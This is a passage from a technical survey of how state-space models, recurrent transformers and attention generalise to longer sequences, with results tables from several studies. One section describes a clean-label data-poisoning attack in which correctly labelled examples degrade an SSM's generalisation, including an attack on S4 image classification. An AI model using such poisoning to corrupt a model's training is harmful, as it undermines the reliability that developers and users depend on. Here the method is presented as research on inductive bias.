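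A model that only multiplies its state by diagonal matrices also can't distinguish two orders of the same items, because the product of diagonal matrices is the same in any order. The product of dense matrices can depend on order. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that an SSM with a dense matrix for each input can simulate any machine with a finite number of states. As in the dense solution to parity, each of the machine's states has its own entry in h, and each input's matrix moves the 1 to the entry for the next state.

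Several designs were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 items and tested on sequences of 500. In the table, the random machine has five states, five possible inputs and a randomly generated rule for the next state. Each cell gives the scaled accuracy at the training lengths, then at 500 items.

| Model | Parity | Addition modulo 5 | Random machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrices | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
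| 2 × 2 blocks | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.16 |
| Diagonal, negative values allowed, no added term | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.00 |
| Mamba (two layers) | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| LSTM | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The plain diagonal model solves parity at 500 items and fails on the random machine, while Mamba does the reverse. Both are SSMs with diagonal matrices, so SSMs don't all share a single inductive bias. The plain diagonal model can flip or rescale its state but can't overwrite one value with another without an added term, while Mamba can overwrite but not flip. On the random machine, one input often leads to the same next state from several different states. Overwriting is useful there because the network can usually discard much earlier inputs, whereas in parity every earlier item still affects the answer.

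Model size doesn't explain the results in the parity column, since the plain diagonal model has only about 65,000 recurrent weights and the dense one has nearly 17 million. The diagonal model is biased towards parity even before training. Ebrahimi and Memisevic froze its recurrent weights at random values and trained only the output layer, and it learned parity perfectly from two examples. This requires at least one of the H numbers in its state to flip sign, which happens with probability 1 − 2^−H. When they added a term that depended on the input, accuracy on strings of 400 bits fell almost to chance.

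Before these experiments, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal had argued in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba-style models are no better at state tracking than transformers, despite having a state. Their example is a row of balls repeatedly swapped in pairs. With five balls, no Mamba-style model of fixed size can track a given ball's position through swap sequences of every length. The proof relies on a conjecture about circuits, as *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) points out, although experiments support its conclusion. Negative multipliers don't remove this limit for diagonal models, and Grazzi and colleagues found that Mamba did badly on the five-object task with or without them. A single-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the version with only pairwise swaps.

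### Four classes of state tracking

Parity and the five-object task are two points on a longer scale. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides such tasks into four classes, each of which includes the ones above it in this table:

| Class | Example | What a network has to know |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | let x = 4, with no later change | the value that x was given |
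| Aperiodic | x = 4, and later x = 2 | the last value written to x |
| Soluble | x = x + 5 | a running total, modulo some number |
| General finite | swap x and y | which value is where after every swap |

Parity is a soluble task, and rearranging five objects is a general finite one.

The paper's benchmark, StateBench, compares the classes on closely matched sequences. Each sequence begins as a general finite problem that mixes swaps with new constants, and the easier versions replace the swaps with other instructions. Suppose x is 4, y is 2, and the next instruction swaps them. The soluble version subtracts 2 from x and adds 2 to y. The aperiodic version sets x to 2 and y to 4, and the r-trivial version sets both variables back to their initial values. All versions have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions, so neither can explain a difference between classes.

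The researchers trained six models from scratch, each with 275 million parameters, on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The models were two transformers, two Gated DeltaNets (GDNs) and two hybrids of GDN and attention.

| Architecture | R-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no positional encoding | fails just beyond the training lengths | does not generalise to longer sequences | not fully learned |
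| Transformer, rotary encoding | works up to about 10 times the training lengths | does not generalise to longer sequences | not fully learned |
| GDN, no negative eigenvalues | perfect | perfect | learned, but fails just beyond the training lengths |
| GDN, negative eigenvalues allowed | perfect | perfect | works up to about 10 times the training lengths |
| Hybrids | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | works for longer with negative eigenvalues |

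On r-trivial and aperiodic tasks, the transformers and the GDNs both did well at lengths seen in training but differed on longer sequences, which is good evidence that their inductive biases differ. The results on general finite tasks are weaker evidence, because the transformers also had trouble at lengths seen in training.

Surprisingly, a GDN without negative eigenvalues solved the soluble tasks, which include problems like parity. The proof by Grazzi and colleagues seems to rule this out, but it assumes exact multiplication, and computers round. The 2026 paper gives an example where rounding to two decimal places is enough. The matrix has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. When each product is rounded, the matrix maps the state (0.12, 0.15) to (0.11, 0.16) and back again, so the state alternates, as parity requires. With exact arithmetic, the state would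 move from (0.12, 0.15) to (0.1152, 0.1536) and stay there.

This proves that a solution exists, but not that the trained GDN uses it. The way StateBench builds its soluble tasks may also allow a shortcut. In the example with x and y, the only values in use are 4 and 2, so "add 2" can only mean a change from 2 to 4. A network that tracked the values in use could often work out a variable's new value without knowing its old one, which would make the task nearly aperiodic. Testing the same models on randomly chosen increments would distinguish between the two explanations.

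StateBench examines whether practical problems need this kind of tracking, using short Python programs from CruxEval. It measures the share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. This share is typically low for r-trivial and aperiodic sequences (a median of 0.08) and high for soluble and general finite ones (about 0.75). The Python programs clustered at both extremes, so at least some ordinary code seems to need the harder kinds of tracking.

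But a suitable architecture doesn't guarantee that a model will learn such tracking from ordinary text. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues, yet without any training on StateBench, both it and Olmo 3 reached only about 90% on aperiodic tasks and were at chance on general finite ones at every length. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier classes but fell to chance on the two harder ones once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

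### Architecture or training lengths

Mamba fails on parity because of the range of its multipliers, but its failures on long ordinary text seem to have a different cause. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied published Mamba models that were trained on contexts of 2,048 tokens and whose perplexity rises sharply on longer texts.

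One explanation for these failures on long texts is that the texts put the model into states that did not occur in training. Training always starts from a state of zeros and stops after 2,048 tokens, so the later layers learn to process only the states that occur early in a text. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the values in the state were spread almost twice as widely after 8,192 tokens as after 2,048. Models that failed on long texts also depended far too much on the opening tokens. Removing those tokens changed the predictions a lot, even though the tokens were thousands of positions back.

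If this explanation is right, training the model on a wider range of states should fix the problem without changing the architecture. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training but started each sequence from the final state of a different sequence. After 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token contexts worked on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. So the architecture allowed weights that worked at these lengths, but ordinary training had not found them.

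More training made the problem worse. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens handled longer texts well early in training, and began to fail on them only after training on at least 7.5 times as many tokens as standard scaling laws recommend for a model of that size. Longer training usually improves predictions at familiar lengths, so accuracy at familiar and unfamiliar lengths can move in opposite directions within a single model, which is inconsistent with the uniform-gap explanation.

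*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem using images of handwritten characters. Mamba reads small patches from random places in an image, each labelled with its position. It then reads queries that each name a position, and must predict the patch there. For the default model, each training sequence had up to 1,024 image patches followed by 1,024 queries.

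Extra patches helped at first because they contain more information about the picture, and results were best at about twice the training maximum. At about four times the maximum, the reconstructions collapsed and became worse than predicting the average patch. Extra queries did far less harm, with accuracy falling only at about 16 times the training number, so the number of tokens alone can't explain the collapse. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that queries are easier to handle because they add nothing new to the state. Patches and queries also differed in training, where the number of patches varied and the number of queries was fixed.

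Enlarging the state had no visible effect on length generalisation, contrary to Chen and colleagues' earlier proposal that an oversized state causes the failure. Adding layers improved the reconstructions, but only changing the training lengths moved the point of collapse. The training lengths also affected how Mamba processed the picture. When the researchers switched pictures partway through, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches showed only the new picture after 8,192 further patches, while a model trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the old one. Training had apparently adjusted how quickly the models forgot to suit the usual sequence length.

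In this study, the transformer's accuracy levelled off when it received more patches than in training. This is probably because each patch came with its coordinates, all of which the transformer had seen in training, and because the order of the patches didn't matter. On StateBench, the GDNs handled long inputs better than the transformers did, whereas in this study a transformer did better than Mamba. These results only suggest a reversal, because the two comparisons use different recurrent models and Rathjens and colleagues tested the transformer on shorter sequences to limit compute.

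A Mamba-style SSM handled longer sequences better than a transformer in a study of filtering, the task of predicting a system's next output from noisy past outputs. In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) trained the SSM and a small GPT-2 on 30-step records from 10,000 random linear systems, then tested both on 50-step records from new systems. The two models had similar errors up to step 30, but after that the GPT-2's error clearly rose while the SSM's stayed fairly stable.

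The SSM did better even though it was smaller, with 662,000 parameters to the GPT-2's 3.3 million. Positional encoding is a more serious confound than this difference in size, because a standard GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and training on 30-step sequences would have left the vectors for positions 31 to 50 untrained. A model can also do well on this test without retaining distant inputs, because the systems are stable and the effect of an old disturbance shrinks by roughly 5% per step in the long run. Fifty steps is only 1.7 times the training length, well short of the point at which Mamba's image reconstructions collapsed.

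### Correct examples that spoil a good bias

Features of the training data other than sequence length can also affect an SSM's bias. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned With Clean Labels* that adding one correctly labelled example can make an SSM generalise worse to longer sequences.

In their setting, a small "teacher" SSM labels the data and a larger "student" SSM learns from it. Their matrices are the same for every input, so the output is a weighted sum of past inputs. Take a student whose state has eight numbers, with multipliers a₁ to a₈ and all its other weights fixed at 1. An input k steps back then has the weight

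w_k = a₁ᵏ + a₂ᵏ + … + a₈ᵏ

The teacher's weights are w_0 = 8 and w_k = 1 for every k ≥ 1. The student matches them at all lengths if one of its multipliers is 1 and the other seven are 0.

The student now trains on a single sequence of length seven, a 1 followed by six 0s. At the end the 1 is six steps back, so the label is w_6 = 1. The student can fit this label with one multiplier at 1 and the rest at 0, or with all eight at about 0.707, since 8 × 0.707⁶ ≈ 1. The second solution gives w_12 ≈ 0.125 instead of 1, so it would be wrong on longer sequences. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, so only the student's bias can determine which one it learns.

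If the multipliers start close to zero, training tends to find the right solution. Each multiplier grows at a rate proportional to its fifth power, so one that is twice as large as another grows 32 times as fast. The largest therefore reaches 1 while the others are still near 0, and they stay there because no error remains to correct.

The harmful example is a sequence with its 1 in the second-to-last place. Its correct label is w_1 = 1, so fitting it requires the eight multipliers to add up to 1. The right solution meets this requirement, and the solution with eight equal multipliers does not. But training on this example changes all the multipliers by the same amount, whatever their size, which removes the largest multiplier's initial advantage. Slutzky and colleagues proved that, from some starting points, training with both examples fits the data perfectly and still ends at a solution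 that is wrong on longer sequences.

However, the minimum damage that the theorem guarantees is very small. With eight multipliers and sequences of length seven, it is an error of 0.001 in a weight that should be 1. The experiments are stronger evidence that the effect can be large. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, adding such examples raised the error from 0.001 to 0.05 in the theorem's setting. In a more general SSM, which also learned its other weights, the error rose from 0.19 to 16.6. Slutzky and colleagues also attacked S4, an earlier SSM, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Adding 500 correctly labelled pictures with imperceptible noise reduced accuracy on the targeted test pictures from 70% to 10%, but only ten pictures were targeted.

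Slutzky and colleagues conclude that inductive bias depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the training examples together, a point that applies beyond SSMs. If an architecture ranked all solutions in a fixed order, and training always chose the highest-ranked one that fit the data, then adding an example that this solution already fits would never change the choice. In the SSMs they studied, adding such examples does change it, so the bias can't be a fixed property of the architecture. Ebrahimi and colleagues' dense SSM, which needed mixed training lengths to generalise from final answers, is a milder case of the same dependence on training examples.

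The proof covers only some starting points, possibly a small fraction of them. Those it covers are all close to zero, whereas modern SSMs usually start from multipliers designed to preserve memory. Slutzky and colleagues also didn't run the same attacks on transformers or LSTMs, so their results don't show whether SSMs are unusually vulnerable.

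## Reusing one transformer block, and the effect of how the input is encoded

A state-space model applies the same update to each item in turn. A transformer can also reuse a step, by passing the whole input through the same block repeatedly. Each pass processes all the items at once, so the recurrence runs through the network's depth rather than along the sequence. The number of passes can grow with the problem, whereas an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of blocks.

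Jung and colleagues compared the two designs on a version of the ball-swapping task. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the network has to report who holds which ball at the end. The task belongs to the general finite class, the hardest of StateBench's four. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps and gave only the final answer.

### One block against seven

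The recurrent transformer follows this rule, starting from H_0 = 0:

H_k = F(H_{k−1} + E(x)), for k = 1, …, K

H_k holds the vectors for all the items after pass k, E(x) is the encoded input, and F is a transformer block with the same weights on every pass. Adding E(x) each time keeps the original list of swaps available. K is the number of swaps, so a ten-swap problem gets ten passes, although the network doesn't have to process one swap per pass.

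The fixed transformer has seven blocks with separate weights. Training problems average six swaps, but the longer ones take more passes and more operations per pass. Seven blocks therefore come closest to the recurrent model's average compute, at 44.8 million operations per example against 41.8 million. The fixed transformer has about 1.4 million parameters, compared with the recurrent model's 240,000.

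Each cell below gives the percentage of problems with all five balls right, then the percentage of individual balls right. Guessing would get 20% of individual balls right.

| Swaps | Recurrent | Fixed, seven blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 (in distribution) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 11–19 | 90.6% / 97.5% | 28.1% / 53.9% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% / 36.1% | 0% / 20.2% |
| 40–80 | near zero / chance | near zero / chance |

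The two designs perform equally well in distribution, so a shared curve cannot give both 90.6% and 28.1%. These are averages over only three training runs, but the gap is far larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.7 points for the recurrent model). The result refutes a shared curve on this shift. It doesn't show the other half of the distinct-bias explanation, that the same preference does harm on another shift, because the recurrent model does at least as well at every length.

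The recurrent model's accuracy also falls too steeply to be explained by small errors accumulating at a steady rate. If the chance of a mistake were the same on every swap, 90.6% accuracy at about 15 swaps would imply about 82% at 30 swaps, because 0.906² ≈ 0.82, but the model scored 4.6% on 20 to 40 swaps. The learned step therefore works less well on long inputs, even though its weights are the same.

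The two models are matched in compute only at the training lengths. On a 15-swap problem, the recurrent model makes 15 passes through its block, while the fixed model still has seven blocks. Part of the recurrent model's advantage may come from taking more steps rather than from reusing one block. Limiting the recurrent model to seven passes at every length would separate the two causes.

### Recurrence without extra passes

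In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) kept the number of passes fixed on a different task. Their networks read a shuffled list of statements such as "A is B" and had to decide which of two candidates is connected to a given starting point by a chain of statements. The chains had 3 to 6 links in training and 7 to 12 in the OOD test.

They trained several versions of the same four-layer transformer from scratch. One gets six identical "pause" tokens after the question, which give it extra positions to compute in but carry no information. Two others fill six positions with the network's own output, feeding the final vector at each position into the first layer at the next. Comparing these with the pause version therefore comes close to isolating the effect of this feedback.

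On chains of lengths seen in training, the feedback versions were nearly perfect and the pause version was only slightly less accurate. On longer chains the feedback versions did clearly better, although they still made only six passes. So, at least on this task, recurrence can help even without extra passes for harder problems.

The training data again fit more than one rule. The correct candidate tended to appear at the end of fewer statements than the wrong one, a clue left by the way the problems were generated. Cheng and Zhang built pairs of problems that differed only in this clue. Reversing it strongly affected the pause version's accuracy but affected the feedback versions much less, which suggests that the pause version had partly learned to use the clue instead of searching.

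Another version learned to write out the chain before answering. Its accuracy was high in distribution but the lowest of any version on longer chains, apparently because it used a similar clue to choose its first link. Unlike the other versions, it was shown the correct chains during training, so its failure could come from the objective rather than from the lack of feedback.

### Absolute positions and whole sentences

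For the results above, Jung and colleagues gave the network each swap as a single token and used no positional encoding. The network could still recover the order of the swaps because each token attends only to earlier ones. The researchers then changed these two choices separately. For the input, they wrote each swap as a template sentence of about six tokens, such as "Entity 0 and Entity 3 swapped balls". For the encoding, they added a standard set of sine waves that mark each token's absolute position.

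The recurrent design is the same in every row of this table, which gives the share of problems with all five balls right.

| Input form | Positions | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per swap | none | 100% | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| One token per swap | absolute | 100% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Sentences | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentences | absolute | 100% | 0.3% | 0% |

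Absolute positions are harmful when each swap is one token, but without them the network can't learn swaps written as sentences at all. This is probably because the network has to match the two names that belong to the same swap, and position is the obvious guide. Sentences also make the input longer, with about 60 tokens for ten swaps and about 114 for 19, so a longer problem goes much further past the trained positions than it would with one token per swap.

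The attention formula shows how absolute positions can prevent reuse. Write e_t for the vector that describes swap number t, p_t for the code of its position, and W for the weights that turn their sum into a key. Leaving out normalisation, the score of that swap for a query q on the first pass is:

q · W(e_t + p_t) = q · W e_t + q · W p_t

The first term depends on the swap itself, while the second depends only on its position. Training adjusts the second term for the positions that swaps occupy in the training data, but doesn't test it at later ones, where some of the slow sine waves take values that never occurred in training. For example, counting from the first swap, the wave sin(t/100) reaches 0.10 at the tenth swap but 0.19 at the nineteenth. A network can fit the training data perfectly with a computation that depends on the first ten codes, yet give different results at the eleventh.

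*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives an example of a step that does carry over to longer inputs. In one looped transformer trained to follow chains of up to 12 relations, the position that produces the answer attended to the next relation in the input on each pass, and it continued to do so on longer chains. Reusing a block therefore requires a cue that selects the right item at new positions, as well as an update that is correct once the item is selected.

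If unfamiliar codes cause the failure, repeating familiar ones should repair it. Jung and colleagues tested this with a periodic encoding, which gives swap t the position

p̃_t = p_first + ((t − 1) mod P)

With P = 2, the swaps alternate between two position codes, so the eleventh has the same code as the first. Accuracy on problems with 11 to 19 swaps rose from 18.0% with absolute positions to 87.1%, nearly as high as with no encoding. However, in a larger recurrent model, rotating through five codes gave only 49.5%, against 99.0% for two codes, although training had covered all five. One possible reason is that each of the five codes appears at most twice in a training problem, which has at most ten swaps. The network could learn to treat those two appearances as special cases, then fail on the third and fourth appearances in a 19-swap problem. With two codes, training already includes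 up to five appearances of each.

Absolute position encodings sometimes help. Sinusoidal encodings helped Chang and Bisk's transformers count modulo 10 on longer sequences, whose position codes had already appeared in training. The effect of an encoding depends on the task and on which position codes the training data covers.

### Larger models and more passes

Jung and colleagues also varied the size of the shared operator. In this table, "blocks" is the number of distinct blocks in the fixed model and the number of blocks repeated on each pass in the recurrent models. Width is the length of each item's vector. None of these models has a positional encoding.

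| Model | Width | Blocks | Parameters | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 128 | 1 | 0.24 million | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent | 128 | 4 | 0.83 million | 98.2% | 23.1% |
| Recurrent | 256 | 4 | 3.3 million | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Recurrent | 512 | 1 | 3.7 million | 98.0% | 15.1% |
| Fixed | 256 | 12 | about 9.6 million | 38.1% | 0% |

The 12-block fixed model has nearly three times as many parameters as the best recurrent one and still gets nothing right beyond 20 swaps, so a shortage of parameters can't explain its failure. Parameter count doesn't explain the recurrent scores either, because the model with four narrower blocks does much better than the one with a single wide block. But these comparisons don't control for compute. On a 30-swap problem, the four-block recurrent model applies 120 blocks and the fixed one applies 12. The recurrent model also took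 about twice as long to train.

Jung and colleagues ran a trained two-block recurrent model for more passes than there were swaps, and found that the extra passes helped only up to a point. On 20 to 40 swaps, 25% more passes raised accuracy from 20.0% to 29.4%, while three times as many gave 24.4%. On 40 to 80 swaps, accuracy stayed near chance at every number of passes tested. If each pass carried out one swap, extra passes would leave the answer unchanged or make it worse. The improvement therefore suggests that the passes gradually refine an answer, though it comes from a single training run.

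Three runs per design are enough to establish the large gaps, but not to rank similar models reliably. The best recurrent model's three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points on 20 to 40 swaps, but a six-block recurrent model of half the width ranged from 10.8% to 29.4%. The half-width model averaged 27.3% with two alternating position codes and 19.3% with none, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

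### Different cores in one recurrent loop

The experiments so far put one kind of block, a transformer's, inside the loop. Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, kept the loop and changed what was inside it. Their networks read a stream one observation at a time, like an ordinary recurrent network, but apply the same core T times to the state before moving on:

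Z_s(t + 1) = R(Z_s(t), C_s), and Z_{s+1}(0) = Z_s(T)

Z is the state, C_s is the encoding of the s-th observation, and R is the core. With T = 1, this is an ordinary recurrent network. The state has a fixed size and carries over from one observation to the next.

One task uses nested brackets of 30 kinds, at most five deep. After each bracket, the network must output the closing bracket that the innermost open one needs. Training strings had at most 40 brackets, and the main comparison tested strings of 1,280 to 2,560. The test strings were also unusually regular, with one open bracket followed by a long run of pairs that close immediately, as in "[()()()". In the other task, the network is given only the part of a maze around its current position and must find the shortest route. The mazes measured 19 × 19 in training and 39 × 39 in the test.

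The cores differed in whether the weights that combine parts of the state depend on the state itself, as in attention, and in whether the core mixes the numbers within each vector non-linearly. A transformer does this mixing with its feed-forward layer, a small fully connected network applied to each vector separately. Takashiro and colleagues kept the encoder, the decoder and T the same, and tested most cores with and without a feed-forward layer. In AKOrN, a design related to attention, the vectors behave like coupled oscillators.

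| Core | Parameters in the bracket task, without / with the layer | Effect of the layer on larger mazes | Effect on longer bracket strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1.34 / 1.31 million | large gain | gain |
| Attention | 1.36 / 1.42 million | large gain | gain |
| AKOrN | 1.30 / 1.33 million | large gain | gain |
| LSTM | 1.37 / 1.34 million | slight loss | large gain |
| Mamba-2 | 1.18 / 1.23 million | slight loss | large gain |

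The cores with high OOD accuracy mostly had both properties. The transformer and AKOrN with a feed-forward layer did well, and an LSTM with the layer was competitive with them. MLP-Mixer, which has the second property but combines positions with fixed weights, scored well below the stronger cores despite having 1.39 million parameters.

Parameter counts differ by at most a fifth, so size is an unlikely cause. Compute is harder to rule out, because the LSTM and Mamba-2 cores also ran their own loops within each of the T passes. In a separate maze experiment, a standard LSTM cell used as the core did worse than a transformer block. Different designs called "LSTM" therefore generalise differently even inside the same outer loop.

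The loop itself made a large difference. Standalone LSTMs, Mamba-2 models and transformers with 16 to 37 million parameters lost accuracy on bracket strings soon after the training length. The looped AKOrN model, with 1.4 million parameters, kept about 80% accuracy on strings of up to 100,000 brackets. However, a network that retains only the most recent bracket, and not the outer one, can still get about half the answers right. If all the AKOrN model's errors fell on the other half, it was right about 60% of the time when it had to remember the outer bracket.

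The evidence that sharing weights causes the gain is weaker. Takashiro and colleagues replaced the five passes through one core with five or ten separate layers, and again ran each version three times.

| Maze model | Parameters | 19 × 19 (in distribution) | 39 × 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core, five passes | 1.16 million | 96.8% | 61.2% |
| Five separate layers | 2.38 million | 91.3% | 50.9% |
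| Ten separate layers | 3.90 million | 77.5% | 44.5% |

They conclude that weight sharing is crucial, but the models with separate layers were also worse in distribution, in the same order, so a shared curve could explain much of this pattern. The 10-point gap between the first two rows on larger mazes is less than twice its standard error. Jung and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because both of their designs were perfect in distribution.

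### Where the architecture ends

In Jung and colleagues' experiment, the encoding mattered as much as the recurrence. On 11 to 19 swaps, replacing the recurrent block with seven separate ones lowered the score by 62.5 points, and adding absolute positions to the recurrent model lowered it by 72.6. The recurrent model with absolute positions scored 18.0%, below the 28.1% of the model with separate blocks and no absolute positions. An experimenter who compared only those two models would have concluded that recurrence hurts length generalisation.

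The positional encoding is part of a network's architecture because it is a fixed operation. Two recurrent transformers with different encodings therefore have different architectures. The same network can read a swap as one token or as a sentence, so the form of the input is a property of the data. But that form determined whether absolute positions helped or hurt, so the bias towards reusable steps is a property of the network and the data together.

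This makes the distinct-bias explanation more plausible for fully specified designs than for families such as "transformers" or "recurrent networks". A claim about a family needs to hold across several reasonable encodings. For example, retraining the GPT-2 from Tang and colleagues' filtering study without its learned position vectors would show how much of its disadvantage against the state-space model comes from attention.

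## Looking up earlier items: where attention generalises better than recurrence

A reusable update works well when the current state contains everything that still matters, but less well when a later question can be about any earlier item. The standard test is associative recall, in which a network reads key-value pairs and then must give the value for one of the keys. In an example from *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the input is A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C and the correct answer is 3.

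Attention can compare the final C with every stored item. A recurrent network has to put the pairs into its state before it receives the question, and pairs in a small state interfere with each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the key for A is (1, 0), the key for C is (0, 1) and the key for F is (0.6, 0.8), and that a linear recurrent layer stores each pair by adding value × key to its state. After A 2 and C 3, the state is (2, 3), and multiplying it by the key for C gives the correct answer, 3. After F 9, the state is (7.4, 10.2), and the same query gives 10.2. Attention with these keys gives A, C and F scores of 0, 1 and 0.8. If it multiplies the scores by 20 before the softmax, C's value gets 98% of the weight and the output is 3.1.

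### Why exact copying outgrows any fixed state

Longer keys leave room for more pairs, but every fixed state has a limit. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this for copying, where a model reads a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D and then has to reproduce it. After the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state. A model with |S| possible states can therefore produce at most |S| different copies, while there are D^L possible strings, so:

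error > 1 − |S| / D^L

A recurrent model with a ten-bit state has only 1,024 possible states. There are 17,576 strings of three letters, so the model can copy at most 5.8% of them correctly. To copy half of all strings of length L from an alphabet of D letters, a model needs a state of at least L log₂ D − 1 bits. This minimum grows with the length of the string, however the model updates its state.

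A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps a key and a value for every symbol, so its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies by finding the earlier occurrence of the last n symbols and outputting the symbol that followed. It can fail only if the string contains the same run of n symbols twice. For n = 6, the chance of such a repeat in a string of 1,000 random letters is below 0.4%.

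For short inputs, the fixed size of a recurrent network's state hardly matters. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet recurrent networks fail to copy strings far shorter than their state could hold. The researchers trained transformers and a Mamba, each with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with about 40 million, the largest LSTM they managed to train. All learned to copy strings of up to 50 symbols perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while that of the transformers declined gradually.

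The counting argument can't explain that drop, because 60 random letters contain only about 280 bits. The recurrent networks must have learned a way of copying that worked only at familiar lengths. Mamba's failures on long ordinary text looked similar, and brief extra training from unfamiliar starting states fixed them, so the same remedy might help with copying.

### Five birth years in a longer text

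*Physics of Language Models*, part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested recall in much larger models. It trained 64 language models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them on 1 trillion tokens of filtered web text. The models were Llama transformers and three recurrent designs: Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention (GLA). GLA adds each new pair to a decaying memory but, unlike Gated DeltaNet, does not correct what the memory already holds.

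The test has five sentences that each give a person's birth year, followed by a question about the first person. Allen-Zhu mixed the sentences with varying amounts of unrelated Wikipedia text. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. These are the results for the models with 8 billion parameters:

| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
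| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% for the better one | at most 50.2% |

Smaller recurrent models had more trouble with 500 tokens, scoring as low as 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters.

Performance on ordinary text doesn't predict these recall scores. The better 8-billion-parameter transformer and the best Gated DeltaNet had nearly the same perplexity on Wikipedia text (9.19 and 9.20) and similar averages on 13 standard benchmarks (67.7% and 68.2%), but the transformer scored 94.6% on recall and the Gated DeltaNet at most 50.2%.

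The training conditions don't explain the gap either. All models of a given size saw the same data in the same order, with learning rates tuned for each design. The recurrent models had some advantages, such as more weight updates and, at the two smaller sizes, training contexts three or four times as long.

The transformers' lead depends on length. They trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens, and with 5,000 unrelated tokens the standard transformers scored at most 2.6%, below the best recurrent models. So attention generalises better at recall when the questions are new but the lengths were seen in training. Beyond those lengths, whether it does better depends on how the transformer handles position.

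### A large state that still loses the answer

The recurrent models had far more memory than the task needs. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each block's state has about a million numbers, or 17 million bits at 16 bits each. A text of 2,000 arbitrary tokens from the models' vocabulary contains only about 34,000 bits, so a single block could in principle store all of it.

But information can be in the state and still be hard to retrieve. In the GLA and Gated DeltaNet models, each key has 128 numbers, so a head can keep at most 128 keys completely separate. Further keys overlap, as F did with C in the small example. This overlap may contribute to the failures, but Allen-Zhu's accuracy measurements can't show whether the models fail to store the birth years or fail to retrieve them.

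Another test suggests that the models have trouble selecting what to keep. In "needle in a haystack" tests, an ordinary text contains one odd sentence, such as one giving 7392041 as the magic number for some word. With about 500 tokens of text, every model scored at least 99.4%. The odd sentence stands out as soon as the model reads it, whereas a birth year looks like the rest of the text until the question arrives.

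In part 4.1 of the series, Allen-Zhu (2025) had found the same weakness in models of up to about 100 million parameters. These models read a shuffled list of links and had to follow several in a row without writing down the steps. With the same training budget, transformers followed 8 links on one version of the task and 16 on another, while the recurrent models followed about 4 on both. On the version with 16 links, the list contained under 1,700 bits, while Mamba-2's state had about 1.2 million numbers.

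The recurrent models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two links. Errors compound over more links, so a model that follows each link correctly 95% of the time will be right only 66% of the time after eight. However, the recurrent models stored about 40% more facts per parameter in their weights than the transformers did.

### Canon layers change the ranking

Before comparing architectures in part 4.1, Allen-Zhu gave them all the same small addition, the Canon layer, which mixes each token's vector h_t with those of the three tokens before it:

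h′_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t−3}

A Canon layer adds the output of a short convolution to the original vector. In the string A 2 C 3, it puts information about C into the vector for 3, so a single attention layer can match a later C to the 3. A standard transformer usually needs one attention layer to copy C into the position of the 3 and another to look it up. The one-layer transformers that Allen-Zhu trained to copy 500 tokens needed vectors of at least 128 numbers without Canon layers and only 16 with them.

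Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet include a short convolution, and standard transformers don't. Comparing these models with transformers therefore mixes the effect of the convolution with that of using recurrence instead of attention. Removing Mamba-2's convolution lowered its performance to that of basic GLA, so much of its advantage over GLA had come from the convolution rather than its recurrent update.

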